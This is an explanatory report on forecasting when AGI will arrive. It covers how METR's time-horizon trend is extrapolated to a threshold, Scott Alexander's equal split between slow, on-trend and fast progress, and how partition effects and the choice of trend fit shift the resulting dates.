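# Dividing probability between slow, on-trend and fast progress when forecasting when AI will arrive

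## How a trend is turned into an arrival date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled person can. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive and exactly what would count as AGI. They often estimate the date by extending a trend. They pick a measure of AI ability that has grown steadily and choose the level that will count as arrival (the threshold). The trend date is when the measure will reach that threshold if it keeps growing as before.

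Progress may slow down or speed up, so few forecasters expect AI to arrive in the exact month a trend implies. Many divide probability among three scenarios, in which AI arrives later than the trend implies, at about the implied time, or earlier. They use judgment to decide how much probability each scenario gets, and the final forecast depends heavily on that decision.

### Probabilities over dates

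A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster divides 100% among the periods in which the event could happen, and usually reserves some for "never". Adding up the shares for every period up to the end of a given year gives the cumulative probability, the chance that the event will have happened by then. The numbers below are invented.

| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | Cumulative probability at its end |
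|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 12% | 24% |
| 2030 | 14% | 38% |
| 2031 | 11% | 49% |
| 2032 | 8% | 57% |
| 2033–2035 | 15% | 72% |
| 2036–2045 | 16% | 88% |
| 2046–2060 | 7% | 95% |
| Later or never | 5% | – |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2030. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely, here early 2032, when the cumulative column passes 50%. The median is later because the possible dates extend much further after 2030 than before it. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, described AI forecasts this way, with 2030 likelier than any other year but half the probability falling after 2032. So a forecaster who says "2030" and another who says "2032" may have the same forecast, with one giving the mode and the other the median.

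An 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability. In the table it runs from 2028 to about 2050. The mean is the average of all the dates, each weighted by its probability. It works poorly here because a few very late dates pull it well past the median, and it is undefined if "never" has any probability.

### The time horizon

Much recent forecasting starts from a measure that METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run far faster takes eight hours. The team timed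 skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. AI systems tried every task about eight times, and the team scored each attempt as a pass or a fail.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer. For each AI system the team fitted an S-shaped curve to that fall:

probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the system has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is called the system's 50% time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of each horizon against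 the system's release date and drew a straight line through the points. A straight line on such a plot means a constant doubling time, here 207 days, or about seven months.

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI takes. An AI agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies between tasks near the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a contractor, who may need much longer than a colleague who knows the code. METR also counts only coherent pieces of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour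 tasks, not as a 1,000-hour task. A horizon of 2,000 hours would therefore mean a single project that would take one expert a working year.

### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the horizon now is *H* and it doubles every *D* months. After *T* months it will be *H* × 2^(*T*/*D*). Setting that equal to the threshold and solving for *T* gives the extrapolation formula:

time to arrival = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

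The logarithm to base 2 just counts how many doublings separate the present level from the threshold.

In a February 2026 reply to a reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated that AI matched humans on tasks of around 6 hours and that this length was doubling about every five months. If the threshold for arrival is one working year, or 2,000 hours, task length must grow by a factor of about 333 (2,000 ÷ 6), which is 8.4 doublings. At five months each, these would take 42 months, or 3.5 years, putting arrival in August 2029.

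Those inputs are illustrative and now out of date. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart the same month, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives that model's horizon as about 12 hours, double Alexander's starting point. METR published a further update in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

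Alexander concluded that in five years parity would stand somewhere between months and years, but his figures imply more. Twelve doublings in five years multiply 6 hours by 4,096, which gives about 24,600 hours, or twelve working years. He may have been counting in calendar hours, at 8,760 to the year, which would make the total a little under three years.

Kwa and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation with a threshold of one working month, 167 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes in METR's original estimates. Going from there to 167 hours takes 7.5 doublings. At 207 days each, they would be complete in spring 2029, close to the paper's central estimate of mid-2029. The paper's 80% interval is about two years wide, but it covers only noise in the data and choices of method. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to whether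 the trend will change and whether the tasks resemble real work.

### Where the uncertainty enters

The formula has three inputs (the present level, the future rate and the threshold), and a forecaster can be wrong about any of them.

Errors in the present level change the arrival date least, because the date depends on the logarithm of that level. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The top of that interval is about four times the bottom, but the difference is only 2.1 doublings, or less than eleven months at Alexander's pace. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent results, some horizons fell by up to 20%, which moves the date by under two months.

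A harder doubt about the starting level is whether the test tasks represent ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This puts the task length at which the agents succeed half the time at roughly two hours. By May, in contrast, agents had reached the limit of what METR's test suite could measure, and METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Starting from two hours instead of 16 adds three doublings, or fifteen months, to the forecast. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is also widening. If so, progress on real work follows a slower trend, and correcting only the starting level would still give too early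 a date.

Errors in the rate matter more because they affect every remaining doubling. If the doubling time is 20% longer, the wait is 20% longer. At seven months per doubling, the figure in METR's original paper, the working-year threshold is 4.9 years away instead of 3.5. At four months, it is 2.8 years away. METR's estimate of the past rate itself varies with the year the fit starts.

The future rate need not match any past one. Suppose the next doubling takes five months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The 8.4 doublings then take about 29 months. If each takes 10% more time instead, they take about 61 months. Compared with a constant five-month doubling time, the first case brings the date forward by about a year and the second pushes it back by more than a year and a half.

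Some doublings may also be harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data by fitting a flexible curve to the relation between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for AI. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, which means that longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth METR observed. But the longest tasks in the suite they studied take about 30 hours, and they see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the same curve. In the worked example, six of the 8.4 doublings lie beyond 30 hours.

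The threshold is a different sort of problem, because better measurement of AI would not settle it. Someone has to decide what counts. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly on an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An AI that outdid most knowledgeable people given a month for the task would, Ngo argued, surpass humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. They added that a month is roughly when new employees start to be useful. Others would ask for a year of work, or a career's worth. With Alexander's figures the choice has these effects:

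| Threshold | Hours | Doublings from 6 hours | Time to arrival | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 167 | 4.8 | 2.0 years | February 2028 |
| One working year | 2,000 | 8.4 | 3.5 years | August 2029 |
| Ten working years | 20,000 | 11.7 | 4.9 years | around the end of 2030 |

Each tenfold increase in the threshold adds 3.3 doublings, or about seventeen months. So a threshold 120 times higher delays arrival by less than three years, if the trend holds until then. Raising the threshold from one working year to ten delays arrival about as much as lengthening the doubling time from five months to seven.

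Less visible choices also move the date. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%, so a forecaster who requires 80% success adds ten to thirteen months. Reading "one year" as 8,760 calendar hours instead of 2,000 working hours adds nearly eleven months.

No software horizon length obviously corresponds to AGI. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Someone forecasting AGI has to guess how long a software horizon must be before models also have abilities like these. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

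Some forecasters disagree about dates because they have different thresholds in mind. Two people could agree on AI's present level and rate of progress and still name different years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who compare "timelines" are often talking about different milestones. He distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every digital task.

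Once forecasters have fixed a starting level and a threshold, they can calculate when the trend will reach the threshold. The main remaining question is how likely progress is to be slower than the trend, on it, or faster.

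## The equal three-way split and why it gives early dates

The simplest division gives slower, on-trend and faster progress a probability of one third each. Scott Alexander proposed it in February 2026 while arguing with readers in the comments under his essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and those readers raised most of the difficulties with it in their replies.

### The February 2026 exchange

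In the essay, Alexander looks back at *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and projected when AI companies would have that much. Her central date was in the 2050s. Alexander thinks her method was sound but her date was too late, mainly because one of the growth rates she assumed was far too low.

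In the comments, Alexander explained why he expects AGI at all. He said AI had improved enormously in three years, and its ability seemed to follow "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently AI developers use it. Effective compute was on course to grow another 1,000- to 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. A reader replied that Alexander was just tracing a trendline, and that such predictions had a shaky record. The reader thought they were better than nothing but did not justify Alexander's confidence.

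Alexander thought the record was fairly good, and named Moore's law, US GDP and the spread of solar panels as examples. He then said that naively treating slower, on-trend and faster progress as equally likely "suggests 66% chance AGI in next 5-10 years". He could not see why anyone would put the large majority of the probability on progress much slower than the trend.

The 66% was what he thought a person with no special knowledge should conclude, not his own forecast. He argued that doubting a trend is not in itself a reason to expect late dates. In the essay he calls the opposite view the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. People who commit it keep believing that nothing unusual will happen because a model might be wrong, even though the model could err in either direction.

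Another reader thought he was assuming too much. The reader wrote that AGI could be delayed by decades or even centuries if current methods can't produce it, if the industry's finances fail, or if there is a third "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest like the two in the last century. The same reader objected that arrival dates do not follow a bell curve, but the equal split does not need one. It sets the total probability of slow, on-trend and fast progress, and leaves open how the probability is distributed within each.

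### Where the two-thirds comes from

Call the weights on the slow, trend and fast scenarios *s*, *m* and *f*. Arrival before the trend window opens counts as fast, arrival inside it as on trend, and arrival after it closes, or never, as slow. The three weights sum to one, so:

probability of arrival by the end of the window = *f* + *m* = 1 − *s*

If *s* is one third, the answer is two thirds, which is Alexander's 66%. Only the slow weight matters here, so a forecaster who thinks a speed-up is impossible and gives 67% to on-trend progress and 33% to slow progress gets the same figure.

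Alexander's window runs from five to ten years after February 2026, or from early 2031 to early 2036. The equal split puts a third of the probability before that. If the on-trend third is spread evenly across the window, the median falls halfway through, in mid-2033.

This window leaves a lot of room for slow progress. Alexander assumed twelve doublings in five years, which puts his trend date at the start of the window. Twelve doublings in ten years, at ten months each, would still count as on trend, so progress would have to average less than half the speed he assumed to arrive after the window closes. METR's original seven-month doubling time also falls well inside it. Given these numbers, it was fair of him to ask why anyone would bet heavily on progress that slow.

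The formula also locates the median. When the window closes, the cumulative probability stands at 1 − *s*, so the median falls later than that only if *s* is more than one half. It falls before the window opens only if *f* is more than one half. Other forecasts translate into slow weights in the same way:

| Chance of arrival by the end of the window | Slow weight this requires | Odds of slow against the other two combined |
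|---|---|---|
| 67% | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 25% | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 9 to 1 |

Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by early 2036 must therefore put 90% on slow progress. Moving there from the equal split means multiplying the odds of slow progress by 18, which requires evidence 18 times more likely to appear if progress will be slow than if it won't.

Many AI researchers leaned that way not long ago. Katja Grace surveyed thousands of them in 2023, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the results. The median estimate was a 25% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than humans by the early 2030s, and a 50% chance by 2047. Since 2047 is well past Alexander's window, these answers imply a slow weight above one half, roughly two thirds by interpolation. But the respondents were judging a harder milestone than most definitions of AGI,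 and they answered two years before METR published its trend. Their answers were also inconsistent. The median chance they gave AI of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%, although an AI that can do every task can also do that job.

Alexander came back to the slow weight in May, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). Sigmoids are S-shaped curves, which start out exponential and then flatten. He accepts that every exponential flattens in the end, but this does not tell anyone when. For people who know nothing about the causes of a trend he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last, on average, about as long again as it has lasted already. He dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The formula behind that figure is:

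chance of ending within *x* years = *x* ÷ (7 + *x*)

Lindy's law gives a chance of exactly one third that the trend will end within 3.5 years, the time to a working-year threshold at Alexander's pace. The chance is 42% for the five years that twelve doublings take. These figures lend the equal split some support, but they depend on the starting year. Alexander's rule counts from the last change, and in his essay on Bio Anchors he notes a bend in the time-horizon trend around 2024. A two-year-old trend has a 64% chance of ending within 3.5 years. Lindy's law also covers changes in either direction, and the 2024 change was a speed-up, so the rule can't justify a weight on slow progress without some further reason to expect a slowdown.

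### How the trend date makes the forecast early

An equal split does not by itself produce early dates. If the trend date were 2080 and the window ran to 2085, equal thirds would give a one-third chance of arrival before 2080 and a two-thirds chance by 2085, with the median in between. A five-year window is narrow for so distant a date. If "on trend" included progress as slow as half speed, as it does in Alexander's case, a window opening in 2080 would close around 2134 and the median would be about 2107.

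The successors to Bio Anchors show how far the central date can move while the weights stay the same. Cotra's median in Bio Anchors was 2053. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a term for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put more recent growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. If each of these is used as the trend date, with a five-year window and equal thirds, AGI becomes two-thirds likely by 2058, 2048 or 2035 respectively, a 23-year difference that comes entirely from the models and their inputs.

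Current trend dates are also uncertain. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In a January note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) points out that changing a single parameter in the group's model, which sets how quickly successive doublings get easier, can move the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050. A forecaster who uses one value of this parameter to calculate a trend date, then splits probability equally between slow, on-trend and fast progress, leaves most of the uncertainty out of the split.

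### When the trend holds and AGI does not arrive

Alexander's three scenarios describe the pace of progress. If they were ranges of arrival dates instead, the two-thirds result would be true by definition. To infer an arrival date from the pace, he must also assume that AGI will exist once the measured trend reaches the threshold. He addressed this assumption by remarking that tasks of months to years seem long enough for most of what humans do.

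Without that assumption, each pace has its own chance of producing AGI by the end of the window. The overall probability is the sum of those chances, each multiplied by its weight. With invented chances:

| Pace of measured progress | Weight | Chance of AGI by the end of the window | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than trend | 1/3 | 10% | 3.3 points |
| On trend | 1/3 | 70% | 23.3 points |
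| Faster than trend | 1/3 | 95% | 31.7 points |
| Total | 1 | – | 58% |

Chances of 0%, 100% and 100% in the three cases give Alexander's 67%. Here the chance under slower progress is 10% rather than 0%, because the threshold may have been too high or AGI may come by a route that the measure misses.

A drop of nine points is small, but the extra column matters a good deal for sceptics. With the chances in this table, even someone certain that progress will be slow ends up at 10%, so anyone who gives 10% and is less than certain must think the chances are too high. If the chances were 2%, 8% and 20%, for instance, equal thirds would give exactly 10%. A sceptic can therefore answer Alexander's question without betting on a slowdown, by granting that the trend may well continue but denying that it leads to AGI.

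Part of the case for that denial supports only a delay. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than in software when AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because its perception is poor. But METR also found similar exponential trends across other kinds of work. A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 27 to 33 months at Alexander's pace, so AGI would still arrive inside his window even if it had to wait for computer use to catch up.

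Other gaps may not close with more of the same progress. The tasks in METR's original suite are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR had no tasks with repeated exchanges between the AI and a human, so it could not define what a three-year horizon would mean in an ordinary job. AI agents also do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work than when an automatic test scores it. Newsroom America describes one likely cause. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards those that pass a check. This method is hard to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In METR's November tests, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If AGI has to include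 this sort of judgment, AI could reach a software horizon of more than a working year and still not be AGI.

Some forecasters have tried to get round the problem by adding other measures. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds two trends to the time horizon: the leading AI company's revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers at such companies. The speed-up is closer to what the forecasters want to predict. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2x and expects an Automated Coder when it reaches about 20x.

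All three trends led to similar dates, which makes it less likely that the forecast is an artefact of METR's test suite. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgment and admit they may have leaned towards their existing views. The agreement also concerns coding, so it doesn't address the doubts about judgment and teamwork.

### How late the slow third falls

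With Alexander's window, the equal split gives a third of the probability to arrival after early 2036 but doesn't specify how to spread that third over later years. One forecaster could spread it evenly over the ten years after the window closes, while another could spread it evenly up to 2100.

| | Slow third ends in 2046 | Slow third ends in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% likely by | mid-2033 | mid-2033 |
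| 67% likely by | early 2036 | early 2036 |
| 75% likely by | 2038 | 2052 |
| 90% likely by | 2043 | 2080 |

The reader's AI winter belongs in the bottom two rows. A winter that *could* add decades makes the late end of the forecast later but doesn't change the median. The median would fall after the window only if the causes of long delays were more likely than not, which is a much stronger claim than the reader made.

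Alexander doubted that a financial crash would delay AI by decades. If investors lost interest, he guessed, Google would buy its rivals' data centres and hire their researchers, and progress would slip by a year or two. If every American backer gave up, China would reach the same point two or three years later. Another reader replied that a crash would also stop investment in chip factories, so the computing power added each year would stop growing.

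The two guesses belong to different scenarios. A three-year delay moves Alexander's trend date from 2031 to 2034, which is still within his on-trend window. Flat additions of computing power could last much longer and might well delay arrival until after 2036, in the slow scenario.

### Alexander's own forecast

Four months after the exchange, Alexander published his actual probabilities in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. These dates are for when AI could do the jobs. He expects a further wait before it does half of those jobs, with an even chance that the wait is under ten years.

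His February remark used a looser definition, AI at least as smart as humans, so the comparison with equal thirds is rough. It also requires some interpolation. If the probability builds up evenly between the dates he names, it divides like this:

| Arrival | Equal split | Alexander, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before early 2031 | 33% | about 36% |
| Early 2031 to early 2036 | 33% | about 16% |
| After early 2036, or never | 33% | about 48% |

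He gives the slow scenario nearly half the probability, and more than half of that share falls after 2045. In this respect his forecast is closer to the view of the readers who objected than to the equal split he presented to them. But his median of 2034 is only about a year later than the equal split's, because the slow scenario still has slightly less than half the probability, which keeps the median inside the window.

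He also describes a "modal scenario" in which AGI arrives in 2031. He probably means a typical scenario, because his percentages are hard to reconcile with 2031 being the single most likely year. He puts 25 points on the period from June 2026 to the end of 2027, so either 2026 or 2027 must hold at least 12.5. To beat that, 2031 would need more than half of the 25 points he gives to the seven years from 2028 to 2034.

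He argues mainly from the trend. He writes that AI can already answer physics questions harder than most office work, but is held back because it gets confused, shows little initiative, misreads its situation and makes things up. METR's time horizons and similar benchmarks imply that AI will pass human level near the early end of his range. The qualities that benchmarks miss seem to him to be improving about as fast. His argument needs this last claim to get from a long time horizon to AGI, but he supports it only with an impression.

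He points to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a reason AI could arrive earlier. He calls it one of the biggest gaps in his thinking, since nobody knows what happens to progress when AI talent is plentiful and computing power is scarce. Later evidence points towards faster progress. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR credits about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public report.

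His reasons for later dates are more varied. Progress may be harder at the top of the human range, where there is less data to learn from. AI may need a kind of continuous learning on the job that writing notes to itself cannot replace. A worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 may slow progress more than he expects. He also allows that today's AI could be unsuited to real jobs in some way that its more obvious faults hide, in which case AGI could fail to arrive even if the trend holds.

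He names no mechanism for dates after 2045. That quarter of the forecast covers the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and reflects some deference to well-informed people who expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology. The forecasters he mostly defers to, at the AI Futures Project, make similar but smaller allowances. Eli Lifland and colleagues recount that an earlier model of theirs gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown flaws in the model, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. The current model gives a nearly 90% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, which Brendan Halstead lowered to 80%.

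Whether Alexander himself thinks progress will probably be slower than the trend depends on when the window closes. With a window that closes in early 2036, he puts slightly less than half on slow progress. But he says the trend reaches human level near the early end of his range. If the window closed at the end of 2030, the probability of slow progress would be about 64% under the same forecast.

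## How the answer depends on what counts as the trend and how many scenarios there are

Just moving the end of the window changed Alexander's forecast from slightly against slow progress to clearly in favour of it. Other choices matter as much. Before giving the scenarios equal weights, a forecaster has to decide how many to list, which past trend to extend, and how far progress can drift from that trend and still count as on it. Two people with the same beliefs about AI can make these choices differently and publish forecasts years apart.

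### Why equal weights are not neutral

The usual argument for equal weights is the principle of indifference, also called the principle of insufficient reason. Under this principle, someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give both the same probability. For example, a person who knows nothing about the ten candidates in a competition would give each a 10% chance of winning (Ding and Feldman, 2025, *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*).

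The forecaster chooses the boundaries between slow, on-trend and fast progress and could have chosen four scenarios instead of three, whereas everyone who looks at that competition counts the same ten candidates. A forecaster who worries about an AI winter might list a complete stall separately from slow progress. AGI then arrives after the window or never in two of the four scenarios, so with equal weights the chance that it arrives by the end of the window falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Another forecaster, who thinks AI may help to build its successors, might split fast progress in two and get 3/4.

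| Scenarios, equally weighted | Weight of each | Arrival by the end of the window | Median with Alexander's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, on trend, faster | 1/3 | 2/3 | mid-2033 |
| Stall, slower, on trend, faster | 1/4 | 1/2 | early 2036 |
| Slower, on trend, faster, much faster | 1/4 | 3/4 | early 2031 |

All three forecasters are following the same rule, yet their medians span five years.

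The forecaster who added the stall could keep the original answer by giving the stall and slow progress one sixth each. But a stall would then be half as likely as on-trend progress, which the principle of indifference doesn't justify. The forecaster would need some view about how often technologies stall.

The same difficulty arises if a forecaster drops the scenarios and works with the doubling time directly. Suppose the forecaster knows only that task length will double every 2.5 to 10 months, which is between twice and half the speed Alexander assumed. Spreading probability evenly over that range gives a 1/3 chance of a doubling time under five months. But the same range can be written as 1.2 to 4.8 doublings a year, and spreading probability evenly over those rates gives the same outcome, more than 2.4 doublings a year, a 2/3 chance. On a logarithmic scale, where twice the speed and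 half the speed are equally far from the middle, the chance is 1/2. The logarithmic scale seems the most natural for exponential growth, but a forecaster who picks it assumes that speed-ups and slowdowns of the same factor are equally likely.

### Experiments on how people divide probability

Psychologists have found that people's probability judgments shift with the way a question divides the possibilities. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The two questions describe the same event, but the first suggests two outcomes (Sunday is hottest or it isn't), while the second suggests seven, one for each day.

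Ding and Feldman tabulate the original results. In the first study, 94 people answered three questions of this kind. When the wording suggested many outcomes, 49% of answers matched an equal share for each, compared with 19% under the two-outcome wording. Answers of exactly one half were more common under the two-outcome wording, at 19% compared with 8%.

The many-outcome wording might simply make people give lower numbers, so a second study asked 42 people about an event for which that wording should lead to higher ones. They estimated the probability that the week's warmest day would fall on a weekday. Giving each day an equal chance makes this 71%, because five of the seven days are weekdays. The average answer was 72% with the many-outcome wording and 61% with the other wording.

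The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. In a third study, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and learned that the company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants. The median estimate of the applicant's chances was 40% with the two-outcome wording and 23% with the other. Instead of giving estimates, people in a fourth study chose between a sure payment and a bet that one company's shares would rise more than any other's in a 30-company index. The share who chose the bet was 23% with the two-outcome wording and 11% with the other.

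Ding and Feldman repeated these four studies with 603 Americans online. Each person saw all the questions in one of the two wordings.

| Event | Median, two-outcome wording | Median, many-outcome wording | Equal share, many-outcome wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the week's hottest day | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team scoring title | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM rises most of 30 stocks | 10% | 5% | 3% |
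| The warmest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| The applicant gets an offer | 70% | 50% | 10% |

Their main test found a reliable difference for every event except the IBM one. Most effects were smaller than in 2003, and the effect on betting disappeared, with 21% and 24% choosing the risky option. So the wording influences people's estimates, but there is little evidence that it changes their behavior.

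The subjects knew little about these events and had no reason to think hard, so a forecaster who has studied AI for years may be harder to sway. But experts can be swayed too. Ding and Feldman cite work by Feng and colleagues in which experienced human resources staff chose job applicants who varied more along whichever dimension the list used to sort them. Ding and Feldman also count Fox and Clemen's 2005 follow-up to the 2003 experiments among the studies of how expertise and confidence affect the equal starting point.

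*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* offers a model of what people are doing, in which a judged probability mixes the evidence for an event with a prior belief that treats all the events alike. In its simplest form:

judged probability = (1 − *w*) × evidence + *w* ÷ *n*

Here "evidence" is the probability the evidence alone would support, *n* is the number of possibilities on the list, and *w* is the pull towards equal shares. A forecaster whose evidence supports an 80% chance of slow progress, with a *w* of one half, would give slow progress 65% if the list were "slow" and "not slow", 57% if it were slow, on-trend and fast, and 48% if it had six scenarios and only one were slow. The drop to 48% moves the median from after the window to inside it.

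A forecaster can check for this by dividing the future into scenarios in two or three different ways and comparing the total probability each gives for AI arriving by 2036. If the totals differ, the forecast depends partly on the choice of scenarios.

### Thirds as a definition

Some forecasters use "slow", "medium" and "fast" for three equally probable parts of an existing forecast. Statisticians call the two dividing points terciles. In the invented forecast near the start of this report, a third of the probability falls before about September 2030 and another third after the end of 2034. If "fast" means arrival before the first date and "slow" means arrival after the second or never, each has a probability of one third by definition.

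Dividing a forecast into terciles adds no information to it. A person who expects AGI around 2090 can do this as easily as one who expects it next year. Both would give a two-thirds chance that AGI arrives by the end of their own middle period, so that figure is no argument for early dates.

Alexander took the window for his February split from a trend in AI, not from his own probabilities, so the split was a claim about the world and could have been wrong. His June forecast divides differently. If probability builds up evenly between the dates he gave, its terciles fall in spring 2030 and spring 2042, so the middle third spans twelve years, more than twice the width of his February window.

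A forecaster who gives equal odds to slow, on-trend and fast progress may have started with those odds and chosen dates to match, in which case all the information in the forecast is in the dates. But if the forecaster chose the dates first, the equal odds are a claim about how likely each speed is, and they need evidence.

### Which trend

A forecaster who starts by fixing the dates needs a trend to base them on, and METR's data contain several. In early 2026 METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated how fast time horizons had been growing. It got a doubling time of 196 days, which it rounds to seven months, for the whole period since 2019. Starting the fit in 2023 gives 131 days, and starting in 2024 gives 89.

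The table applies each rate to the worked example's 8.4 doublings, counted from February 2026. The last column assigns a one-third probability each to slow, on-trend and fast progress, and counts arrival within six months of the trend date as on trend.

| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Time to arrival | Trend date | Two-thirds likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 4.5 years | August 2030 | February 2031 |
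| 2023 | 131 days | 3.0 years | February 2029 | August 2029 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 2.0 years | February 2028 | August 2028 |

If AI reaches the threshold in February 2029, that would be fast by the longest fit, because it is eighteen months early. It would be exactly on trend by the fit from 2023 and a year late by the fit from 2024. Two people may therefore disagree about whether progress will be "faster than trend" even though they expect AI to reach the threshold on the same date.

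Noise in the data doesn't explain these gaps. METR's 95% interval for the fit from 2023 is 107 to 161 days, while its earlier published interval for the fit from 2019 was 162 to 223 days. The two intervals don't overlap, even though both fits include the later models.

Fitting the trend over a longer period uses more data and reduces the risk of mistaking a temporary burst for a lasting change. A shorter, more recent period reflects how AI companies work now, but the resulting estimates are unstable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Within months, METR's fit to data from 2024 onward gave 109 days on its old set of tasks and 89 days on its new set.

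The choice of tasks accounts for part of that movement. The doubling time from 2023 was 165 days on the old suite, so changing the tasks brings the trend date in the worked example forward by more than nine months. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also had human times measured for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

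Those estimates may affect the rate less than expected. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although allowing for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

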